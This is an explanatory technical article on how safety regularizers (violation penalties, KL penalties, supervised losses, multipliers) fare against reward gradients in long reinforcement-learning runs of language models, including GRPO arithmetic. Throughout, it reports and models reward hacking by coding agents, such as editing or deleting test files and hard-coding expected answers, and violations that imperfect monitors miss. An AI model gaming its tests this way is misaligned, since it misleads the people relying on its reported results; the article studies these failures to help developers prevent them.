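# Safety regularizers against reward gradients: which one prevails over long reinforcement learning

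## What a safety regularizer is and what it means for it to win

A safety regularizer is an extra term that developers add to a model's training objective to keep the model safe while the rest of the objective makes it better at a task. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Developers use this method heavily to teach language models coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. The score usually covers the task and little else, so an unsafe shortcut that raises the score tends to become more frequent unless something in the training counts against it. The regularizer is meant to do that, but it may or may not be strong enough over a long run.

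### A policy, a reward and one training step

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could produce. In reinforcement learning, this assignment is called a policy. A response is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities.

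A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Suppose its prompt contains a bug report and a repository with a test file, and the task reward is 1 if the tests pass when the agent stops and 0 if they fail. The agent can earn the reward by fixing the bug or by rewriting the test file so that anything passes. Researchers call rewriting the tests reward hacking, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as earning high reward without completing the intended task. The paper's list of known methods includes modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

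Released coding agents sometimes cheat on tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three agents on 145 clearly specified programming problems, with test files that the agents could edit. Google's Gemini CLI altered a test file in 0.7% of cases and deleted one in 3.4%. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did not alter or delete test files, but Codex hard-coded expected answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code did so in 2.1%.

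Small rates like these can grow under training. The usual method takes what is called a policy-gradient step. In the setting that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe, the model produces several responses to the same prompt, a verifier scores each by checking the answer or running tests, and the update depends on how the scores compare. For each attempt, the training program computes the parameter change that would make that attempt more probable. It multiplies this change by the amount the attempt's score stands above or below the average, then averages over the attempts:

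g_R = average of (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an attempt, R(y) is its reward, b is the average reward for that prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces y. The reward gradient, g_R, is the direction of parameter change that raises the task reward fastest. Each update moves the parameters a short way along g_R. Many systems also divide R(y) − b by the spread of the rewards, which gives a group-normalized advantage.

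The formula treats an honest pass and a faked one alike. If honest repair succeeds in 40% of attempts and editing the test file always works, their average rewards are 0.4 and 1. This gap of 0.6 pushes the policy toward editing at every update in which both occur.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows how far such a push can go over time in reinforcement learning. Its agents had a stated limit on calls to an outside service. In only a quarter of the training tasks, exceeding the limit let them do more work and so earn more reward. In a run with no active safety term, 18.8% of test attempts at an intermediate stage contained a violation that earned more than any compliant strategy could. After 128 updates, 97.9% did.

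### What developers add to the reward

The simplest regularizer adds an auxiliary objective to the main one, with a coefficient λ that sets its strength. In *Careful with that Scalpel*, Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024) distinguish auxiliary terms that only help the main training from those that measure a property people want for its own sake. A safety regularizer is the second kind. The distinction matters in practice because developers use the KL penalty, one of the most common terms, for both purposes, and someone who keeps it only for stability will drop it once training is stable without it.

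The most direct safety term is a penalty on detected unsafe acts. When a detector finds an edit to the test file, it subtracts λ from the score. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) applies such a deduction to the offending action itself, and its examples include edits to test files. In the paper's reinforcement-learning runs on TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell tasks, a penalty on destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was about the same with and without the penalty, but it was only roughly one task in ten, so it had little room to fall.

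A KL penalty needs no detector. It penalizes the policy for moving its response probabilities away from those of a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the checkpoint from which the run started. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and large when the policy favours responses that the reference model almost never produces. If the reference model edits the test file once in a thousand attempts, a policy that does so every time incurs a penalty of about β × 6.9, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes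 keeping the model near its start as a guard against reward hacking. But the penalty measures only the change in probabilities, not whether the change is safe, so it penalizes a new and better way of debugging by the same formula as a new way of cheating.

Developers can also add a supervised loss to the run. The policy then trains on written examples of good conduct as well as its own attempts, and the loss raises the probability of those examples. One example could be a transcript in which the agent reports that a test looks wrong and leaves the file alone. OpenAI's InstructGPT had a term of this form, built from ordinary pretraining text. According to the textbook, that term was meant to repair lost performance on language benchmarks, so it is a precedent for the technique more than for its use in safety.

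The last kind is a limit on a measured unwanted behavior. The developer sets a ceiling, for example that at most one attempt in a hundred may touch the test file. Training then adjusts the coefficient automatically, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it while the policy meets it. A coefficient adjusted this way is called a multiplier.

All four act during reinforcement learning. Safety training that ends before the run begins is a different thing, however thorough it was: it sets the parameters from which the policy starts, and then it exerts no force. If the reward gradient points away from what it taught, nothing left over from it pushes back. (A KL penalty toward the safety-trained checkpoint does push back, and that is the one way in which earlier training can keep an indirect hold.)

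*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large reinforcement-learning run by Xiaomi. Before the run, the developers trained the model on examples in which it recognises and corrects its own reward hacking. During the run, a grader set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero. Of these two measures, only the grader's correction acted at each update. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but the developers had also removed leaked solutions from the training environments and cut off network access, so the low figure reflects all of these measures together. It also counts only the hacks that the grader could confirm.

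### When the two gradients conflict

The safety term has a gradient too. Write g_S for the safety gradient, the direction that improves the safety term fastest. The combined update is then

update = g_R + λ · g_S

with β in place of λ for a KL penalty. Training on this sum with a fixed coefficient goes by the name of weighted sum, or scalarization.

The reward and regularizer gradients conflict when their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is negative. A small step along either gradient then makes the other objective worse. Dividing the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (direct opposition) through 0 (no interaction) to 1 (full agreement).

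Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_R = (3, 1) and g_S = (−2, 1). The dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. The lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine similarity is −5 / √50, or about −0.71. The gradients conflict markedly, yet some values of λ improve both objectives at once. The table gives the update for several values of λ and its dot product with each gradient, which measures how fast a small step improves that objective.

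| λ | Update | Effect on task reward | Effect on safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | +5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0, 2.5) | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | −5 | +10 |

The safety term gets worse when λ is below 1, and the task reward gets worse when λ is above 2. In general, the upper limit of the range where both improve is the lower limit divided by the square of the cosine similarity between their gradients, so the range narrows as the gradients become more directly opposed. At a cosine similarity of −1, the range closes and the point is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small step improves both objectives.

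The definition of conflict as negative cosine similarity comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, who studied models learning several tasks together, in supervised and in reinforcement learning. They argue that conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objective curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and the step damages the other task more than one would predict from the gradients. Their remedy, projection, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. *GTA* (2025), which trains text classifiers on a supervised and a reinforcement-learning loss together, instead keeps only the reinforcement-learning part whenever the two conflict. If the supervised loss were a safety loss, that rule would remove it from every update where it conflicted with the reinforcement-learning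 loss.

### What counts as winning

A claim that the safety term "won" can refer to a single training step, to the end of training, or to the model's behavior in situations the term never scored, and it can be true in one of these senses but false in another.

A regularizer wins a single training step if it contributes more to the update than the reward does. This is the easiest comparison to measure, but it predicts the final outcome poorly. With a KL penalty, the policy and the reference model are identical at the first update, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero and the reward alone sets the direction. The balance can reverse later in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, until the policy hardly moved.

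The endpoint depends on which behaviour scores highest after the penalty is subtracted. In the running example, editing the test file scores 1 − λ and honest repair scores 0.4, so honest repair scores higher only if λ exceeds 0.6. Shen derives the same condition more generally, showing that the penalty must exceed the reward gap between the best violating strategy and the best compliant one. This condition describes an ideal optimum, which a real run may not reach. In Shen's reinforcement-learning experiments on a four-billion-parameter model, profitable violations occurred in 12.5% of attempts before training and in 70.8% after training on the task reward alone. With a penalty of 1 for any violation, profitable violations fell to zero in 48 attempts, though 8.3% of attempts still broke the rules in a less profitable way.

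A safety term can also win so completely that the agent fails at its task. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no task reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid all violations by doing nothing. A low violation count therefore means little without the task score.

Developers usually care most about how an agent behaves outside its training tasks. An agent that has learned not to tamper with test files may still tamper with an audit log. Shen tested this by training agents on resource allowances and then giving them software-release tasks in which the rules on evidence changed midway. Agents trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts safely, against 53.1% for agents trained on the task reward alone. In a harder variant, where an approval message created new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. Training with the penalty helped even with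 rules the penalty had never scored, but more than a third of those agents' attempts in the harder variant were not completed safely. The evidence comes from one small model in synthetic workflows.

### Four routes to erosion

Erosion is the loss, during training, of a safe behaviour that the regularizer was meant to preserve. It can happen in four ways, which require different fixes.

The reward advantage of a violation can grow during training until it outweighs the safety term, whose coefficient is fixed. Suppose λ is 0.7, enough to cover a gap of 0.6 between the expected rewards for editing the test file and for repairing the bug honestly. If the run then moves on to harder bugs, which the agent can honestly repair only 10% of the time, the gap rises to 0.9 and editing the test file again scores higher, even after the penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) states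 as a mathematical proposition that no fixed penalty can ensure the permitted choice if the competing value can grow without bound. Rewards in coding runs usually have a ceiling, so a sufficient penalty is possible in principle, provided the developer knows how large the gap can get.

A safety regularizer's gradient can vanish. Li and Shi point out that when a method compares attempts at the same prompt, a score that is equal for all of them provides no training signal. The same is true of penalties. If the agent edits the test file once in a thousand attempts and each prompt gets 16 attempts, about 98% of prompts produce no edits, so the penalty has no effect on them. This is mostly harmless, since the penalty has an effect again once edits become common enough to appear among the samples. The other extreme is worse. If every attempt at a prompt edits the file, every attempt takes the same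 deduction, and subtracting the average cancels it.

A safety term that measures a property badly can show a good value even after the property is lost. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *EvilGenie* illustrates the problem, although its agents were not being trained. On nine ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some defensible answers, Codex hard-coded the expected results in 44.4% of cases, but none of the three agents altered a test file. A penalty on test-file edits would therefore have been zero despite the hard-coding. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports the same pattern after training with a penalty computed directly from a monitor's readings. The monitor raised no alarm at the final check in any run, yet in one run the penalty had failed to keep reward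 hacking low.

Developers can also withdraw the term. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published reinforcement-learning system, leaves out the KL penalty on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that did the same. One was Skywork-OR1, whose developers found that the penalty held the policy too close to the reference model and stalled its progress in mathematics. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the term and also reported substantial gains. The reasons for dropping or keeping it concerned performance. *Scaling Up RL* weakens the term instead of removing it, periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy so that learning can continue. After such a reset, the KL penalty measures distance from the newer model, so if that model has already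 begun to edit test files, the penalty discourages the policy from stopping.

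## Work out where the conflict will settle

When a safety term has a fixed coefficient, training moves toward a violation rate at which the task reward and the safety term cancel out and the policy stops changing. A developer can estimate this rate before the run from the extra reward that a violation earns, the coefficient, the starting violation rate and the share of violations that the detector catches. The length of the run mainly determines whether training reaches that rate. A run can look safe for a long time even if it is heading for near-total violation.

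### The balance condition

Training comes to rest where the combined update is zero:

g_R = −λ · g_S

At a resting point, the two gradients are directly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −1, and the reward gradient is λ times as long as the safety gradient. The gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) in the earlier example are not directly opposed, so no λ balances them, and the parameters would keep moving until the gradients changed. With a larger λ, the gradients still conflict, but the resting point moves to where the reward gradient is longer relative to the safety gradient, which usually means the policy earns less task reward.

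A toy model is enough to work out where the conflict will settle. In it, every attempt is either a violation or compliant, p is the violation rate, and the only parameter is the log-odds of a violation, z = log(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are about −4.6 at a rate of 1%, 0 at 50% and +4.6 at 99%. When z rises by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. If a violation earns Δ more task reward than a compliant attempt, the reward gradient is therefore p(1 − p)Δ. This model gives the endpoints and delays below, and experiments show how far to trust them.

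### A penalty on violations: all or nothing

If the developer subtracts λ from the score of every violation, the net gain from a violation is Δ − λ. The gradient of the whole objective is then p(1 − p)(Δ − λ), which has the same sign at every violation rate between 0 and 1. Training therefore raises the rate until nearly every attempt is a violation if Δ exceeds λ, and drives it toward zero if λ exceeds Δ. The balance condition holds only at those two extremes, where the attempts no longer differ, or when λ = Δ, where the gradient is zero at every rate. No value of λ makes training settle at an intermediate rate such as 5%. With Δ = 1, a penalty of 0.99 leads to the same endpoint as no penalty, only a hundred times more slowly.

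Detectors miss some violations. If the detector catches a share q of them, the average penalty per violation is qλ, so training suppresses violations when qλ is greater than Δ and promotes them when it is less. Suppose Δ = 1 and λ = 2. At q = 0.8, the average penalty is 1.6 and the net gain is −0.6, so training suppresses the violation. If q falls to 0.4, the average penalty falls to 0.8 and the net gain rises to +0.2, so training promotes the violation even though λ has not changed. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the general point that reward optimization can favour violations whenever their expected reward, after penalties, is higher than that of compliance.

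By the same condition, the penalty λ must exceed Δ/q. If Δ is 1 and the detector might catch only 40% of violations, λ must be above 2.5. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct answer. If a violation turns certain failure into certain success, Δ equals that reward. A penalty of 0.5 times the reward then cannot deter the violation even with perfect detection, a penalty equal to the reward can at most cancel the gain, and a penalty of twice the reward works only if the detector catches more than half of violations. The paper recommends a penalty that changes the reward enough to discourage a behaviour but does not become its dominant component.

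False alarms weaken the penalty too. If the detector also flags a share f of compliant attempts, those attempts lose fλ on average, so the penalty separates the two kinds of attempt by only (q − f)λ. With λ = 2 and q = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.35 reduces the separation to 0.9, which no longer offsets a gain of 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that a difference of the same kind governs training on an unreliable task reward. It is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. From their equations, they predict that the sign of this difference decides the direction of training and its size affects only the speed. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with reinforcement learning and deliberately flipping some of the checker's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8%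 of held-out problems at the start. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with a perfect checker, 18.6% at a difference of 0.7, 13.4% at zero and 0.16% at −0.1.

The sign came out as predicted, but the endpoint remains untested because even the run with the perfect checker stopped far from full accuracy. The experiment also concerned code correctness, not safety. The arithmetic for λ assumes raw rewards, but *TAP* (2026) reports that a larger penalty barely changes a violation's share of the update once training standardizes rewards within each group.

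### A KL penalty: a settled rate in between

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so it can balance the reward at an intermediate rate. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For a single prompt, the policy π that training looks for maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all responses y and the probabilities must add up to 1. Add a term μ(Σ π(y) − 1) to enforce that condition, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

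R(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

Since β and μ are the same for every response, rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Hence

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, and notes that Todorov derived the same form in control theory in 2007 and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

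If violations earn a constant Δ more reward than compliant responses, the odds of a violation at the optimum are the starting odds times exp(Δ/β). In log-odds, this is z* = z₀ + Δ/β, where z₀ is the reference model's log-odds of a violation. The table applies this to a reference model that violates in 1% of attempts.

| β | Final violation rate, Δ = 1 | Final violation rate, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
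| 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.218 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The log-odds shift smoothly with 1/β, but the rate climbs steeply once the odds approach one to one. With Δ = 1 and a starting rate of 1%, halving β from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the final rate from 11% to 60%. To keep the final rate within a chosen limit, a developer needs a β of at least Δ divided by the difference in log-odds between the limit and the starting rate. For the same Δ and starting rate, a 5% limit requires a β of at least about 0.61.

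Only the ratio of Δ to β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used a β of 0.005 in most of their runs. At that setting, the formula predicts that a behaviour that starts at 1% will rise to 50% if it earns 0.023 more than the alternative, and to 99.6% if it earns 0.05 more. A penalty of that size may keep a run stable, but it would not keep a violation rare if the violation earned clearly more reward.

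The KL penalty is weak here because the amount it subtracts for a change of behaviour is bounded. For a move from a 1% violation rate to certainty, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6β, however serious the violation is. Changes in wording can incur a much larger penalty. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty computed token by token adds up over hundreds of tokens of reasoning but applies to a decision only once. The paper studies a model's decision to accept or redo its own answer, and the argument seems to apply to a decision to edit a test file as well. If so, most of a logged KL value may come from changes in phrasing, which makes the total a poor indicator of whether the policy has begun to commit violations.

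Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative result from their equations. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad responses goes to either 0 or 100%. With any positive β, their model has a single stable balance point between those extremes, and it moves toward one of them as β shrinks. Their experiments set β to zero, so they don't test the result for positive β.

### How long the run takes to get there

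The toy model also gives the speed. For two kinds of attempt, the KL divergence is

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

and its derivative with respect to p works out to z − z₀, the distance in log-odds from the reference model. Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts this into a gradient in z. If each step moves z along the combined gradient, then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · (Δ − β(z − z₀))

where time t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The bracket reaches zero at z₀ + Δ/β, which is the endpoint found above. The factor in front does not move the endpoint, but it sets the pace. It is about 0.01 when the violation rate is 1% and 0.25 when the rate is 50%, so the same incentive acts 25 times as fast on a common violation as on a rare one. The cause is sampling: an update can favour violations over compliant attempts only to the extent that both occur.

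With Δ = 1, β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 1%, the equation gives these times:

| Violation rate | Time units from the start |
|---|---|
| 2% | 53 |
| 5% | 89 |
| 10% | 103 |
| 50% | 123 |
| 90% | 157 |

The rate takes 53 units to rise by its first percentage point, but only 20 to rise from 10% to 50%. A trial stopped at 50 units would show a rate just under 2%, although the run's endpoint is 99.6%.

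Such a trial also wouldn't show whether β was large enough. With β at 0.5, the rate eventually settles at 6.9%, but after 53 units it is 1.8%, compared with 2.0% when β is 0.1. An evaluation of 1,000 attempts would be too small to distinguish the two runs, because the standard error at these rates is about 0.4 percentage points. The curves start out together because the KL penalty is close to zero near the reference model. Even with no penalty at all, the rate would reach 50% only 15 units sooner, at 108 units instead of 123.

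Safer starting behaviour lengthens the delay much more than it lowers the endpoint. If the reference model violates in 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the run at β = 0.1 takes about 1,150 units to reach a 50% violation rate, more than nine times as long, but it still ends at 96%. A penalty that is slightly too small has a similar effect. With no KL penalty and the net gain of 0.2 left by weaker detection in the earlier case, the rate takes 257 units to reach 2% and 541 to reach 50%, which makes a nearly sufficient penalty the hardest kind to judge from a short run.

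Ratios between these times carry over to real systems, although the units are not the steps of any particular system. At β = 0.1, the rate takes about 2.3 times as long to reach 50% as it takes to double from 1% to 2%. If the doubling took 200 steps, the rate should reach 50% near step 465. Group-normalized advantages change the calculation because dividing by the spread of the rewards enlarges the signal from rare events. In Rad and colleagues' equation for a perfect checker, the pace of the log-odds depends on the square root of p(1 − p). Without a KL penalty, going from 1% to 50% then takes about 20 units instead of 108, which is 3.3 times the doubling time.

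Small language models show a delay of this kind. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for producing one film quotation, with no credit for a near miss. One seven-billion-parameter model produced the quotation in 3.52% of samples before training. It made no visible progress for 40 steps, then improved quickly and finished at 99.9%. The behaviour was harmless, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well in the same way.

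A second delay occurs when honest work is also improving. The research group Geodesic built a toy model with three options: failing, solving the task honestly for an average reward of 0.8, and a hack that always earns 1. When the hack starts out much rarer than the honest solution, the policy learns the honest solution first, because both options earn more than the policy's average reward but the policy tries the honest one more often. Once honest work dominates, only the hack still earns more than the policy's average, and further training shifts the policy to the hack. A developer who stopped training between these two stages would see high reward and good behaviour.

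Wang and colleagues found in real training runs that early readings can mislead. They made controlled edits to a reward model, the model that scores responses, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each version. They then measured the gap between the scores that the original reward model and stronger judges gave the policy's responses. Before training, they forecast how six edits would rank by their effect on this gap. The forecast matched the measured ranking almost perfectly after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160 to 200 the ranking had reversed and the correlation was −0.77. Three replacements of the whole reward model kept their order, so reversal is not inevitable.

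### Where real runs depart from the calculation

Wang and colleagues also ran the closest available test of the KL endpoint. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs of 400 steps, they raised the reward for headers and lists and compared three values of β. The early rise in formatting was about the same at all three, as the equation predicts. Later in training, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0025 increased the extra formatting only from 3.9 to 7.4 elements per response, whereas it should have quadrupled if the endpoint scaled with 1/β.

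The runs behaved as if training included an extra KL penalty of about 0.0065, larger than two of the three coefficients the researchers had set. In a later test, the estimate was 0.0029 when the reward for formatting rose and zero when that reward fell. The formula can therefore overstate how far a policy will drift, but a developer cannot rely on the difference as a safety margin. The runs measured formatting, and no comparable test exists for safety violations.

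A large network may also be unable to reach the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the network cannot represent that optimum, training tends to collapse onto a few rewarded responses. The argument is theoretical and its prediction qualitative. If it is right, the final policy depends partly on which rewarded responses training collapses onto, and those could be either honest repairs or edits to the test file.

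Chance also matters, because each update uses a limited sample of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended far apart, depending on what the policy sampled in its first few steps. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* shows the same spread in real training, where the direct penalty failed in one run but kept reward hacking low in two others with different random seeds. The equation describes average motion, so one run with little reward hacking is weak evidence that the next will turn out the same way.

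#### Violations that training never samples

The equation assumes that violations occur often enough to earn reward. If they never occur, the update has nothing to reinforce, and rare violations can take many steps to appear. A system that samples 512 attempts per step, as Wang and colleagues' did, would take about 195 steps on average to produce a violation that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per attempt.

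Clay and colleagues measured how much the starting rate matters. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which one model produced the quotation from 0.48% to only 10.0%, and another model's rate from 0.31% to 0.71%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the second model to produce the quotation 7.96% of the time, the same reinforcement learning raised its rate to 92.5%. Models that started at 0% stayed at 0%.

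Partial credit removes much of this protection. When Clay and colleagues scored responses by their closeness to the quotation, the model that had stalled at 10.0% reached nearly 50%. On a mathematics problem, another model rose from 3.92% to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps, but reached only 10.2% when rewarded for the final answer alone. A violation could presumably grow from a low rate in the same way if its intermediate stages are rewarded.

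#### Parameters shared across prompts

The toy model covers a single decision, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on one kind of task can therefore change behaviour on another, even one where the violation never occurred. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that could use a familiar key or switch to a hammer. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the agents' initial habit. But in one run, the probability of switching under one of the game's rules rose by 93 percentage points even though the agent had never tried the hammer under that rule. Whether the agent had learned to switch across the run as a whole predicted the change far better than how often it had tried the hammer at that decision.

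The essay *Physics of RL* explores the same effect in a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning aimed at the reward itself. A style of reasoning that raises reward in many environments is reinforced in each of them, so it can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. Developers therefore need the violation rate to be low wherever the same habit would raise reward, and a rate near zero on one class of prompts is not enough.

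#### A reward gap that moves

Δ also varies. It widens on harder tasks and narrows as the agent's skill grows, so averaging it over prompts can give a badly wrong endpoint. Suppose β = 0.1 and the agent starts by editing the test file in 1% of attempts. On a bug it cannot repair, every honest attempt scores 0, the gap is 1, and edits end at 99.6% of attempts. On a bug that honest attempts repair 40% of the time, edits end at only 2.5%, because successful repairs earn the same reward as edits and the optimum multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor. Using the average gap of 0.6 in the formula would have given 80%. The 2.5% figure assumes that the agent can learn which repairs work. If edits spread first, they replace the honest attempts it would have learned from.

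A developer can measure the incentive at the start. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, scored them, and computed the covariance between a behaviour and the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance with the reward is p(1 − p)Δ, the reward term in the equation for dz/dt. Their forecasts from the covariance matched the direction of all 20 changes they had counted as predictable and explained 82% of the movement in formatting and length over 200 steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related log-odds equation that predicted reward gains across training runs after the developers fitted its one constant to a single run.

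Wang and colleagues also found that the incentive itself can change during training. In one test it doubled by the later checkpoint, and in another it changed sign. They recommend recomputing the covariance at checkpoints. The safety calculation also needs recomputing, because new values of p, Δ and q give a new endpoint. A multiplier automatically makes part of this adjustment, but it can respond only to violations the detector flags.

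## Choose how the safety term enters the update

The estimates of where a run will settle are valid only if λ and β act on the update at their stated values. Many training programs rescale rewards before they compute the gradient, so the same coefficient can have a strong effect or none, depending on where the developer puts the safety term. Rescaling changes a penalty inside the reward along with the task score, but it doesn't affect a separate loss, whose gradient enters the update at the size set by its coefficient.

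### GRPO step by step

Li and Shi report that reinforcement learning for agents has largely converged on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy produces a group of G responses, often 8 or 16.
2. A scorer gives each response a reward R_i, after subtracting any penalty.
3. The program computes each response's group-normalized advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation, from the rewards in that group.
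4. It puts A_i in the place of R(y) − b in the policy-gradient formula. A positive advantage makes a response more probable, a negative one less probable. When the program reuses responses for several updates, it also limits how much a single response can contribute.
5. If there is a KL penalty, the program adds its gradient as a separate loss.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so a penalty in the reward works only through comparison between attempts at the same prompt. The calculations below apply these steps to groups of eight attempts by the coding agent that can edit its test file.

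### Groups with no safety signal

A penalty that all eight attempts share cancels with the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so λ can act only in groups that mix violations with compliant attempts. For a violation rate p, the chance of such a group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

a formula that *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) derives for safe and unsafe responses. With eight attempts and a violation rate of 1%, it gives 7.7%. At 99% it gives 7.7% again, and at 50% it gives 99.2%. Larger groups help: with 64 attempts, 47% of groups are mixed at either extreme.

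*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that when every response in a group is unsafe, only a KL term still acts. It uses this to explain why GRPO restored safety only after the researchers enlarged the prompt set. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how many groups lacked a signal.

Some systems drop uniform groups to save computation. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a method for safety training, leaves out prompts on which the model always fails or always succeeds, because their gradient is zero. That is sound for a single update, but a prompt on which the model always violates the rules then drops out of the training data and needs separate monitoring. Li and Shi note that DAPO's filter discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. If such a filter checks only task success, it also discards groups in which all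 eight attempts pass but one of them edited the test file, even though the penalty would have been the only source of learning in those groups.

### Groups in which λ makes no difference

Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests and one edited the file. Seven rewards are 1 and the eighth is 1 − λ, so the mean is 1 − λ/8. The violating attempt lies 7λ/8 below the mean, and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. Dividing one by the other gives

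A = −(7λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

λ cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 100: −2.65 for the violation and +0.38 for each compliant attempt. Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which changes −2.65 to −2.47, but λ still cancels. *TAP* proves more generally that a lone violation's advantage can't go below −√(G − 1), however large the penalty. The squared advantages in a group always add up to G, so a larger penalty can't enlarge that group's update either.

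The size of this effect depends on the λ the developer intended. In the log-odds model used earlier, on prompts where every attempt passes and 1% of attempts violate, the average push against violations is 0.026 with division by the standard deviation and about 0.0087λ without it. GRPO's push is therefore about 30 times as strong as that of an undivided penalty when λ is 0.1, equally strong when λ is 3, and about a third as strong when λ is 10.

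Normalization also removes any partial benefit from a penalty that is slightly too small. Suppose the agent cannot fix a bug honestly, so seven attempts score 0 and one earns a reward of 1 by editing the test file. With λ at 0.99, the edit still earns 0.01. On raw rewards, this penalty would slow the growth of edits a hundredfold. Under GRPO, the edit gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as with no penalty.

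### Mixed results: where λ matters

When honest attempts differ in task success, the standard deviation no longer scales with λ alone. Suppose three honest attempts repair the bug, four honest attempts fail, and one attempt passes by editing the test file. The table gives the resulting advantages.

| λ | Test edit | Honest pass | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
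| 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.56 | +0.24 |

The edit's advantage turns negative at λ = 0.57, which is the gap between its task reward of 1 and the other attempts' average of 3/7. At λ = 1, training treats a faked pass the same as an honest failure. Setting the reward of every confirmed hack to zero, as Xiaomi's grader did, has the same effect.

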